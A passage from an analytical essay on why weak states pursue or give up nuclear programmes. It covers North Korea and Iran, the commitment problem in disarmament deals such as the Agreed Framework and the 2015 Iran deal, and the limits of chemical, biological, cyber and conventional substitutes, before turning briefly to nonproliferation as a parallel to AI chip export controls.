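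Brewer concludes that latency made Iran less safe. Iran's nuclear capability grew from 2023 to 2025 while Israeli attacks became bolder, and its work on weapon design helped persuade Israel to strike in June 2025. But Iran also lost most of its conventional deterrent in that period. That loss alone could explain why Israel became bolder, so the correlation doesn't show how much the nuclear programme contributed.

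Kelly (2025) draws the opposite lesson, that Iran's mistake was to stop short. He expects small states hostile to the West to conclude that they must rush to build a bomb, as North Korea did, or face air strikes. Some Iranian officials seem to agree. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*.

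Kelly is probably right that Israel would have been far more reluctant to bomb Iran if Iran had had several deliverable warheads, but it is much less clear that Iran could have got them. In 2023 or 2024 Iran would have needed months to build a bomb even if it rushed, and Israeli intelligence had penetrated the country deeply enough to kill Hamas's political leader in a Tehran guest house. In the 1990s Iran had no working enrichment plant, so it would have had to keep a weapons programme secret for a decade or more.

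The two readings are compatible, because a state stays vulnerable until it has a usable weapon, and stopping it looks more urgent as it gets closer to one. Leif-Eric Easley, a professor in Seoul quoted by The Independent, similarly called Iran a textbook example of what can happen to a state that gets close to a bomb.

Iran spent four years in that position before Israel bombed its enrichment plants, so latency does not explain the timing. The earlier model suggests that Israel attacked because its expected losses from a war had fallen. Suppose that preventing an Iranian bomb was worth 40 to Israel throughout, after allowing for the chance that Iran would never build one. If Israel expected losses of 60 from a war while Hezbollah's rockets and Iran's missiles were intact, it would have held back. If the expected losses fell to 25 after the autumn of 2024, it would have attacked even if the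 nuclear programme had not advanced. American policy also changed. President Biden had urged Israel not to hit the nuclear sites in 2024, and President Trump let it go ahead in 2025.

A third reading gives more weight to Iran's actions in the region. Al Majalla's *Iran and global lessons in nuclear deterrence* describes the 2026 war as partly an attempt to reduce Iranian influence, though it still treats the nuclear programme as central. Iran's support for armed groups did lead to direct clashes with Israel, which struck Iran in April and October 2024 in response to Iranian missile attacks. But North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island in 2010, and nobody bombed its nuclear sites.

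The answer probably differs between the two wars. In June 2025 Israel mainly wanted to stop a nuclear programme, and Iran's conventional military weakness gave it the chance. By February 2026 Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins, so fear of an imminent bomb explains less. Trump has long insisted that the war was meant to prevent one, and the surviving uranium gave him some reason to worry. But an attempt to overthrow the government fits better with hostility towards it and the belief, after the protests, that it was weak.

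### Other differences between the two countries

The table compares North Korea before its first test with Iran before the attacks of June 2025.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Ally of the United States most exposed to retaliation | South Korea, which opposed a strike | Israel, which wanted one |
| Distance to that ally | A shared border, with the capital in artillery range | About 1,000 kilometres |
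| Conventional deterrent | Intact | Badly damaged in 2024 |
| Great-power protection | China, which feared a collapse on its border | China and Russia made no military threats on its behalf |
| Leaders' position on the bomb | Apparently agreed | Divided or undecided |
| Enemy intelligence | Poor | Very good |

The ally's position may matter most. In both cases the United States worked with a regional ally that would suffer much of the retaliation for an attack. South Korea tried to hold the United States back, while Israel attacked first and the United States followed. 38 North traces the difference partly to history. Koreans remember a war that destroyed their country, and many hoped to reunite with the North, whereas Israelis remember wars that secured their state and were less willing to let a threat grow after October 2023.

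The Diplomat (2025) treats China and Russia's restraint in June 2025 as a warning to North Korea about relying on others. That restraint also sets Iran's case apart from North Korea's. Iran was a useful partner to both China and Russia, but neither had as much to fear from its defeat as China had from a collapse in North Korea.

Intelligence also made a difference. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges that outsiders had not known about. Israel knew enough to kill Iranian scientists and commanders in the first hours of its 2025 attack.

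Besides determination, a government that wanted to follow North Korea's example would therefore need a target like Seoul within artillery range and a neighboring great power that feared its collapse more than its bomb. Hardly any weak state has both, and those with neither are the most vulnerable while they are building a bomb.

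## Why weak states distrust disarmament deals with a dominant state

A government that cannot protect a half-built nuclear programme could try to trade it away. The dominant state would avoid a war, and the weak state would escape sanctions or bombing. Such deals are hard to make and even harder to keep because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from an agreement now, but both know that at least one will later have a reason to break it.

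In a disarmament deal the problem develops in steps:

1. The weak state gives up something it can't quickly replace, such as enriched uranium or a reactor.
2. It now has less to bargain with, so attacking it or making new demands costs the dominant state less than before.
3. The dominant state's main promise is to refrain from attacks and sanctions, and it has to keep that promise for as long as the weak state stays disarmed.
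4. A new president, a new quarrel or a revolt in the weak state may give the dominant state a reason to break the promise.
5. No court or stronger power can hold the dominant state to its word.
6. The weak state foresees all this, so it refuses the deal or keeps something back.

The dominant state also worries that the weak state could restart its programme in secret after receiving aid or sanctions relief, so each side wants the other to go first. If cheated, the dominant state may face a new nuclear power, which is serious, but the weak state's government has more to lose because it may be overthrown.

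### How power weakens a promise

Estimates collected in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) put the success rate of American threats at only 18 to 31 percent, which is poor for the world's strongest state. One explanation is that its targets believe its threats but not its assurances, the implied promises to leave them alone if they comply. As Monteiro put it, America's opponents must believe they will suffer "if and only if they defy us".

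Let *t* be the chance of punishment that a weak state expects if it refuses a demand, and *a* the chance it expects if it complies. Let *H* be the harm the punishment would do and *K* the value of what it would have to give up. Leaving aside any reward, it should comply if

(*t* − *a*) × *H* > *K*.

Suppose *H* is 100 and *K* is 35. Against a moderately strong opponent, *t* might be 50 percent and *a* 10 percent. Complying then avoids an expected loss of 40, which is more than *K*, so the weak state complies. Against a dominant state, *t* might be 90 percent and *a* 60 percent. Complying then avoids an expected loss of only 30, which is less than *K*, so the weak state refuses, even though the threat is almost certain to be carried out. Pauly recounts that a senior Bush administration official, asked in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, replied, "Take a number." That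 remark may have raised *t*, but it gave Iran no reason to think that complying would help.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes strong states' failure to win concessions to weak states' concern for their reputation. A weak state that gives in may look like an easy target for more demands, so it may resist, even at great harm to itself, to discourage them. The stronger side could compensate by asking for less or paying more, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate the problem and offer too little. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think a weak state may resist simply because it expects more demands whatever it does, and so gains nothing by giving in. A larger payment could rescue many deals if Sechser is right, but if Cebul and his colleagues are right, it would do little to persuade a government that expects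 to be overthrown anyway.

Cebul and his colleagues tested their theory on 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan and threatened to challenge nearby American forces if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily superior in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the average effects in points, on five-point scales for the two beliefs and a four-point scale for willingness to resist.

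| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was militarily superior | +0.45 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| China had kept its earlier deal | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.35 | −0.25 |

Power made China's promise less believable, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so respondents became more willing to give way. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but does not show that powerful states are worse at coercion. Cebul and his colleagues suggest the balance could reverse if a threat is already highly believable, because extra power would then add little to it. US threats against most weak states fit that description, but the researchers did not test whether the balance reverses. Their respondents were also citizens of a superpower considering another country's islands, which is very different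 from a government deciding whether to disarm.

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls the trade-off between believable threats and believable promises the "assurance dilemma". His book adds that punishment may follow compliance even if the dominant state's negotiators are sincere:

- The same sanctions may back several demands, so meeting one of them brings no relief. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons.
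- An ally or a legislature may punish the weak state against the negotiators' wishes.
- A confession may reveal something new and lead to further demands. Iraq in the 1990s tended to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew.

Pauly compared how the governments of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran saw threats and promises when they decided whether to concede. He used archives, interviews and captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, and found that concessions followed stronger assurances more closely than stronger threats. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If he believed that, *t* and *a* were equal, and no sanctions could have been severe enough to make him comply. Iran is a partial exception, because the threat of attack apparently made it scale back its weapons work in 2003 without any assurance.

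Other scholars give assurances a smaller role. The introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes many failures of coercion to demands so severe that conceding them would endanger the target. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, presents a model in which assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. In disarmament talks these explanations overlap, because a demand to give up a possible deterrent is much more severe if the promise offered in return is doubtful.

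### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. It tied each North Korean step to an American one.

| Stage | North Korea's part | The American part |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and stop building two larger reactors | Send fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, and begin easing trade restrictions within three months |
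| Once much of the work on new reactors was done | Let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made | Deliver the main nuclear components |
| On completion, with a target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling the old plants | Finish two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material |

South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the reactor project. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and both sides agreed to work towards full diplomatic relations.

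Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and confirmed the freeze for eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, were never finished. The United States carried out its side of the deal less well. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing and disliked paying for the oil, which often arrived late. Washington kept most sanctions until 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002.

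By then North Korea had been buying enrichment technology in secret for several years. After the confrontation over this in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The United States said North Korea had broken the agreement, which committed it to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea banning enrichment plants. North Korea said the United States had failed to deliver the reactors or normal relations. It also complained that President Bush had put it in an "axis of evil" and that the Pentagon had named it as a possible nuclear target in a leaked review.

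Both accounts are largely accurate. North Korea began secretly buying the technology before Bush took office, so his hostility can't explain the purchases, but American delays might. North Korea may have bought it in case the United States broke its commitments, or it may have meant to cheat all along, and Washington would have had difficulty telling which.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main obligations were to:

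- run only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years;
- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, for 15 years;
- disable the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium;
- accept unusually close inspections, some of them for up to 25 years.

In return, the other parties lifted UN and European nuclear sanctions, along with American penalties on foreign companies that did business with Iran. Washington kept its sanctions over missiles, terrorism and human rights, and its ban on most American trade with Iran.

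Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to act first. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, and sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. But the United States could easily reverse its concession. Congress left its sanctions laws in place, so the president had to renew waivers every few months, and the administration did not have to seek repeal of those laws until October 2023. If Iran broke the deal, the other parties could also restore UN sanctions through the "snapback" procedure.

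The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran went slightly over its heavy-water limit twice in 2016 and corrected this by exporting the excess. President Trump nevertheless withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored the American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019.

Trump argued that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups, that its limits would expire, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. Iran answered that inspectors had confirmed its compliance, and that fear of American penalties had kept many banks away even before 2018. Iran has the better case on the narrow question of who broke the deal first, because Trump's main complaints were about the deal's terms, not breaches of its limits. Iran had misled inspectors about its old weapons work, but American intelligence had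 publicly described that programme in 2007.

Pauly shows how the Obama administration tried to make its promise believable. It separated the nuclear issue from its other quarrels with Iran and limited how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. He also finds that Iran came to the table only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded. These methods helped produce an agreement but did not bind the next president. Trump's stated reasons for leaving the deal included the issues that Obama had left out to reach it.

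### Attacks during negotiations

American and Iranian officials held five rounds of nuclear talks in the spring of 2025 and planned a sixth for 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The two governments were negotiating again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later recalled asking Trump's envoy whether he had ever negotiated in fear of death (Deccan Chronicle, *Have You Ever Negotiated Fearing Death*, 2026). He said in October that Iran had no trust in the Americans, citing diplomacy that had ended in war (Sputnik, *'We have no trust in the Americans'*, 2026).

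Trump said of the 2025 attack that he had given Iran 60 days to agree and that it came on day 61. If Iranian leaders believe the attack punished them for refusing, it made American threats more believable, but if they think it would have come anyway, it made American assurances less believable. Pauly notes that talks can hide preparations for war, as when Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding to attack. The 2026 war better supports the view that the United States would have attacked anyway, because its aims included toppling the Iranian government. Both attacks made it more dangerous for Iran to negotiate a deal, although neither punished it for honouring a finished one.

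The Islamabad Memorandum, an interim agreement reached in June 2026, did little to restore trust. According to Libnanews' *Full translation of the Islamabad memorandum*, both sides promised to stop fighting permanently. The United States would begin lifting its naval blockade at once and finish within 30 days, while Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to commercial ships. A reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion and the end of sanctions depended on a final agreement, due within 60 days. An American official described economic relief as a "dial" that Washington would turn up in response to good behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Inside the US-Iran MoU* (2026).

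Within a week the two governments disagreed about what they had already exchanged. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Washington tied the release of frozen Iranian money to future commitments, while Iran said some of it had already been released. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the agreement. US Central Command said its July strikes hit sites linked to attacks on Western forces and commercial ships. Araghchi said Washington had ended the memorandum by violating a key provision, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). In November he asked what the point of a deal would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes" (NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*).

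### Possible remedies

Ratifying a deal as a treaty would make it only somewhat harder to abandon. Ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Without it, a deal can be easy to undo, and 47 senators warned Iran in March 2015 that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". But presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. If each presidential election carried a 20 percent risk that the winner would abandon a deal, the chance of the deal surviving four elections would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Ratification might lower that risk, mainly because two-thirds of the Senate would already have supported the deal.

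Step-by-step exchange limits what either side can lose at once. If each side delivers what it promised in ten equal parts, a cheated party loses only one part before it stops. This works well for oil deliveries or sanctions relief, but a deterrent does not divide evenly. A state that gives up nine of its ten bombs may still deter an attack, and it loses that protection only when it gives up the last. The dominant state's promise not to attack lasts indefinitely, so that state never finishes delivering its side. Small steps also create more deadlines to miss, as the Agreed Framework showed.

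Third parties can hold money, carry messages and report violations, but they need power to enforce a promise. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in exchange for access to $6 billion of its oil revenue, with Qatar overseeing the funds. Pauly recounts that after Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any. European governments opposed the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal, but the trading channel they built to get around the sanctions completed only one transaction. Pakistan's prime minister signed the Islamabad Memorandum as a mediator, according to the Greek site Sofokleous10 (2026), but signing it did not oblige Pakistan to defend Iran. A guarantor strong enough to stop the dominant state would have to be something like another great power, and a weak state in extreme self-help has no such protector.

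A weak state can also protect itself by keeping the ability to restart its programme. Iran did this under the 2015 deal, and its enrichment after 2019 penalised the United States for leaving. But the same ability makes the weak state's promise less believable, and in Iran's case it eventually helped bring on an attack. Iran refuses to give up its highly enriched uranium but has suggested diluting it under IAEA supervision, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). Diluted uranium would take longer to turn into a bomb, which would give Washington more warning, but Iran would still have material it could enrich again.

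Companies in the dominant state that profit from a deal could lobby to keep it. In December 2016 Boeing agreed to sell Iran 80 aircraft with a list price of $16.6 billion. Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal cancelled the sale before Boeing had delivered any. Iran tried the idea again in April 2025, when Araghchi advertised contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for new reactors. The Boeing case is only a partial test, because other sanctions kept most American firms out of Iran and few had anything to lose. But a president would probably give a company's profits little weight against their own view of national security, especially if the weak state is as unpopular in Washington as Iran is.

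### Promises that worked

Despite these problems, Pauly counts at least partial concessions in 15 of 21 attempts to use threats against a nuclear programme. The figure includes temporary concessions, and governments that distrust an assurance usually refuse the deal, which leaves no agreement for the other side to break. Five of the 15 concessions came from opponents of the United States: Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1994, Libya in 2003, and Iran in 2003 and 2015. None of the five led to a lasting settlement. American and British officials reassured Libya's Gaddafi by privately showing him how much they already knew, so that a confession would not give them new reasons to punish him. This helped close the deal but did not protect him in 2011.

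Four of the other concessions came from states that relied on American protection: West Germany, South Korea, and Taiwan twice. Washington could threaten to reduce its support if they continued their programmes. It also had its own reasons to keep defending them if they stopped, so its assurance didn't depend only on goodwill. An opponent of the United States can't rely on any comparable American interest in defending it.

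The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows that a promise not to attack an opponent can last. President Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under inspection. Cuba refused the inspections and the pledge never became a formal treaty, but the United States kept it for decades. It did keep trying to undermine Fidel Castro by other means. However, Kennedy made the bargain with the Soviet Union, which could have responded to an invasion of Cuba by moving against West Berlin.

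## Chemical, biological, cyber and conventional substitutes

A weak state that cannot build a bomb safely, and that distrusts the dominant state too much to trade its nuclear programme away, could look for a substitute. The usual candidates are chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and conventional means such as artillery, missiles, allied armed groups and control of a shipping route.

To replace a nuclear deterrent, a substitute has to pass four tests:

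1. It threatens enough harm to outweigh what the attacker hopes to gain.
2. Enough of it survives the attacker's first strikes.
3. The attacker knows about it and believes it would work.
4. Its owner can use it in time to affect the war.

The first test is the hardest for a substitute to pass. The threat of losing a city can deter an attack even if retaliation is unlikely. A substitute that would do twice as much harm as the attack is worth deters only if the attacker thinks retaliation is more than 50 percent likely. If the harm would be half what the attack is worth, the attacker would still gain from attacking even if retaliation were certain.

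The scores in this table are rough judgements, with a small nuclear arsenal for comparison.

| Option | Enough harm | Survives attack | Known and believed | Usable in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small nuclear arsenal | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | If its command survives |
| Chemical weapons | Seldom | Partly | Seldom admitted | Usually |
| Biological weapons | Possibly, but unpredictable | Only while hidden | No, because of secrecy | Doubtful |
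| Cyber attacks | Seldom | Only while hidden | In outline at most | Doubtful |
| North Korea's artillery | Yes, if Seoul believes the high estimates | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's precision missiles | To the North's leaders | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Iran's missiles | Moderate | Better than expected | Yes | Yes |
| Iran's armed allies | Moderate | Badly weakened since 2024 | Yes | If the allies agree |
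| Iran's threat to Hormuz | Large, mostly economic | Yes | Known but discounted | Yes, though the harm builds slowly |

### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

By the mid-1980s American officials were publicly calling chemical and biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb". In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested whether states treat these weapons as substitutes for nuclear weapons. If they do, states that can't get nuclear weapons should seek chemical or biological weapons instead, and states that have nuclear weapons should lose interest in chemical and biological ones.

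Horowitz and Narang count 33 states that pursued chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000 and 31 that possessed them. For biological weapons, they count 16 and 11. They estimated how likely a state was in a given year to start seeking one type of weapon, given what it already had or was seeking. States tended to seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. With other factors held constant, a state seeking nuclear weapons was about five times as likely as others to start seeking chemical weapons. States that already had nuclear weapons almost never did. Horowitz and Narang concluded that the weapons are complements while states are seeking them, but that a state with nuclear weapons has less use for the other two types.

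Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, disputes the second half of that conclusion. In the original data, every state that got nuclear weapons already had chemical weapons, so none could start seeking chemical weapons afterwards. He also found that the file used for the statistics did not match the published lists of programmes. With his own data, which include fewer programmes, having nuclear weapons made no significant difference to whether a state sought chemical or biological ones. Seeking nuclear weapons also made no significant difference once he controlled for other factors.

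Only the link with chemical weapons remained. States that had them were still about 14 times as likely as others to start seeking nuclear weapons. The exact figure is unreliable because so few states have ever sought either kind of weapon, but the link suggests that governments with chemical weapons did not regard them as an adequate substitute for nuclear ones.

Poor Toulabi also finds that when a foreign threat prompted these programmes, the enemy usually had chemical or biological weapons of its own or a stronger conventional army, and seldom had nuclear weapons. A stronger conventional army is part of what a weak state fears from a dominant one, so the popular idea is partly right about the motive. But most programmes were small and had limited aims. He finds that only the American and Soviet biological programmes had both the aim and the means to kill on a nuclear scale.

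### Chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria

Saddam Hussein trusted chemical weapons more than most leaders did. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, he believed they had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s. PBS (2004) reported that in 1991 he ordered his commanders to use them if necessary to protect Baghdad.

The weapons did not deter the coalition from going to war. They may have helped keep it out of Baghdad, as Saddam believed, but the coalition had other reasons to stop. Its United Nations mandate covered only Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush did not want to occupy Iraq or lose his Arab partners. Iraq had also hidden the part of its arsenal best suited to deterrence, a reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The missile commanders had authority to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership. The United States and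 Israel learned of this arrangement only in 1995, so it cannot have influenced their decisions in 1991.

The invasion of 2003 is a better test. American leaders thought Iraq still had chemical weapons, but they expected protective suits to limit the harm to their troops, and Iraq could not reach American cities. The Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam* notes that if Saddam ever needed such weapons to save his government, it was in March 2003. He apparently hoped that France or Russia would arrange a ceasefire, and *Understanding Saddam* argues that a chemical attack would have undercut that diplomacy.

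Syria built a large chemical arsenal, mainly to deter Israel. In July 2012 a government spokesman said Syria would use such weapons only against foreign attackers. Israel nevertheless bombed targets in Syria several times in 2013, as it had in 2007. A sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013 killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes.

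The strikes did not happen, mainly because of politics and diplomacy rather than fear of chemical retaliation. Britain's parliament had voted against taking part, and President Obama was struggling to win support in Congress. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Assad therefore benefited from the arsenal by trading it away, after using it had put him in danger. Syria had not given up everything, and in April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after another sarin attack.

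### Biological weapons and the need for secrecy

Biological weapons could in principle kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, but they are much less suitable for deterrence. To deter an attack, a government has to tell its enemies what it can do to them. If it reveals a biological weapon, they have time to prepare medical and other defences that reduce the harm it can threaten, whereas no comparable preparation would save a city from a nuclear explosion.

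The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention makes disclosure harder still. It bans possession, so a government that announced an arsenal would be admitting to a crime, which could drive away allies and give its enemies grounds for an attack. But an arsenal kept secret deters nobody. North Korea reportedly made the mistake of staying silent in the late 1960s. Its leaders thought their new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response to their provocations, but Washington didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully.

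A vague hint that a state has biological weapons could make an invader more cautious, but it could also persuade the invader to act before the threat grew. The effects of these weapons are also slow and hard to predict, so neither side could be confident that retaliation would do unacceptable damage. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a government responding to an attack than for an aggressor that can choose when to strike.

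### Why revealing a cyber weapon can destroy it

A cyber attack usually depends on a weakness that the target hasn't noticed. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of reported American efforts to stop North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

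Suppose a weak state has secretly found a way to shut down part of an opponent's power grid that would work 80 percent of the time. If the state only claims to have such a weapon, the opponent might give the claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and so see an 8 percent risk. If the state demonstrates the weapon, the opponent will fix most of the vulnerability, and the method might then work 10 percent of the time. The demonstration would raise the risk the opponent sees only from 8 to 10 percent, and would leave the weapon mostly useless.

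The problem is older than computers. In the 1960s the United States was secretly very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

*Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the opponent may struggle to counter it. A weak state facing a dominant one usually meets neither condition, because it has few such capabilities to spare and its opponent has plenty of engineers to work on countermeasures. Deception can help for a time. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how they did.

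A state can also build a general reputation for hacking without revealing any particular method. That reputation might make others hesitate before imposing sanctions, but it is unlikely to stop an invasion. Most cyber damage is temporary, and in a crisis a state may no longer have the access it was counting on.

### Artillery and precision missiles in Korea

North Korea's artillery does well on two of the four tests, because everyone knows about it and it can open fire within minutes. It is less clear how much harm it could do. If leaders in Seoul and Washington accepted Anderson and Press's low estimates, the artillery would deter them less than it did in 1994.

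South Korea has its own conventional deterrent against nuclear-armed North Korea. The South plans to destroy the North's missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent, and to kill the North's leaders if they use nuclear weapons. In 2021 the United States lifted the last limits on the range of South Korean missiles, and in 2024 South Korea paraded a missile with a warhead of about eight tonnes, designed to destroy deep bunkers.

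South Korea's conventional deterrent makes up for its limited destructive power by threatening what Kim Jong Un presumably values most, his own life. It can deter him even if his government would outlive him, as Iran's outlived Khamenei. But it depends on knowing where he is, and it may encourage him to fire first or to delegate the decision to fire. Polls regularly find that about 70 percent of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, so many apparently don't consider the conventional deterrent enough. A weak state would find it hard to copy because South Korea is rich, is allied with the United States, and is next door to its target.

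### What Iran's conventional deterrent did in 2026

After watching Iraq's army collapse in 2003, Iran gave up on matching American forces and set out to make victory more damaging than the United States would accept. ELIAMEP's *The Strategy Iran Built for Forty Years* lists the main elements: large numbers of cheap missiles and drones, allied armed groups, nuclear ambiguity, and the threat to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

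None of this prevented the war. Israel had already weakened Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's missile industry in 2024. Juneau (2026) concludes in *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* that Iran's network of allies failed to deter Israel and the United States. Unlike a state's own weapons, allied groups have interests of their own. Hezbollah has its position in Lebanon to protect, so an attacker can hope that it will stay out of a war or do only part of what Iran wants.

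Iran lost much of its navy and air force and many of its leaders in the first hours of the war, according to The National (2026). Iran still kept firing missiles and drones at Gulf states and American bases, partly because it had buried its missile assembly plants deeper than outsiders realised. The war had killed more than 2,700 people in Iran, Lebanon and elsewhere by the end of its first month, according to Truthout's *The US-Israeli War on Iran Is Incentivizing Nuclear Proliferation* (2026).

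Iran did the most economic damage at sea. About a fifth of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas passes through Hormuz, and the International Energy Agency called the resulting supply disruption the largest in the history of the oil market. Bradford (2026), in *Iran’s Sea Control Does Much More than “Close” the Strait of Hormuz*, points out that Iran attacked commercial ships throughout the Persian Gulf and into the Gulf of Oman. It did not have to sink many of them. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, insurance premiums had surged before Iran hit a single tanker. This helps Iran's threat survive an attack, because bombing cannot easily restore the confidence of insurers and shipping companies.

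The threat was well known but did not deter the attack. According to CFR's *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, planners had tested such scenarios for decades, but the administration did not prepare for the strait's closure. Iran had left the strait open when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, which may have made the threat look like a bluff. Closing the strait also endangers Iran's own exports and angers its customers, especially China.

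A threat can fail to prevent a war and still matter during it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington valued the overthrow of Iran's government at 50 and put the harm from a closed strait at 60, but thought the chance of a closure was 50 percent. The expected harm was then 30, so the attack looked worthwhile. Once Iran had closed the strait, Washington suffered the full harm and had a reason to negotiate a reopening. CSIS's *Iran’s Strait of Hormuz Gambit and the Limits of U.S. Military Power* describes the later stage of the conflict as a struggle of political endurance and bargaining leverage.

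Gulf News' *Control of vital oil waterway emerges as Iran’s substitute* cites analysts who think the Strait of Hormuz became more important to Iran's planners as the country's missiles, drones and allies lost strength. According to Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026), Iran added control of the strait to its red lines but still treated its missiles as central. Iran's advantage may shrink, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines that bypass the strait and now have good reason to expand them.

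### Deterring an invasion or raising its price

None of these substitutes can reliably stop a dominant state determined to overthrow a government. North Korea's artillery has come closest, because it threatened South Korea, an ally whose cooperation the United States needed. South Korea's missiles might also deter an invasion from the North, but American forces help defend the country too.

Iran's conventional means only increased the harm an attacker could expect. They may have helped to discourage a full ground invasion, although Iran's size and the American experience in Iraq explain its absence at least as well. In June 2026 President Trump was still threatening to seize Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal. Chemical weapons also threaten an attacker with harm, mainly to soldiers near the front, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that American leaders were willing to accept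 that risk. Biological and cyber weapons deter even less, since an attacker can't take into account harm it doesn't know to expect.

A state without nuclear weapons can still deter an attacker that cares only moderately about the outcome by threatening to make war more damaging, and Iran used its hold on the Strait of Hormuz to bargain over the terms of a ceasefire. But the threat deters only if the attacker correctly estimates the damage beforehand, and a government facing overthrow may not survive long enough to prove a low estimate wrong. A nuclear weapon leaves more room for error, because an attacker can badly underestimate the chance of retaliation and still find the risk too high.

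## Nonproliferation as a strategy of dominance, and its parallel in AI restrictions

Nothing else could protect a weak state as well as a nuclear weapon, so a dominant state that stops its opponents from getting one preserves much of its freedom to attack them. But the same policy also protects weak states by stopping their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Whether nonproliferation mainly serves strong states is now a question about AI too, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips in ways that resemble the nuclear rules.

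### Strategies of inhibition

The historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States has worked hard since 1945 to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences when those efforts failed. He treats this as a third aim of American strategy, alongside the two that most histories describe, containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets and liberal politics. His "strategies of inhibition" include treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive attacks, which other scholars seldom treat as parts of one policy.

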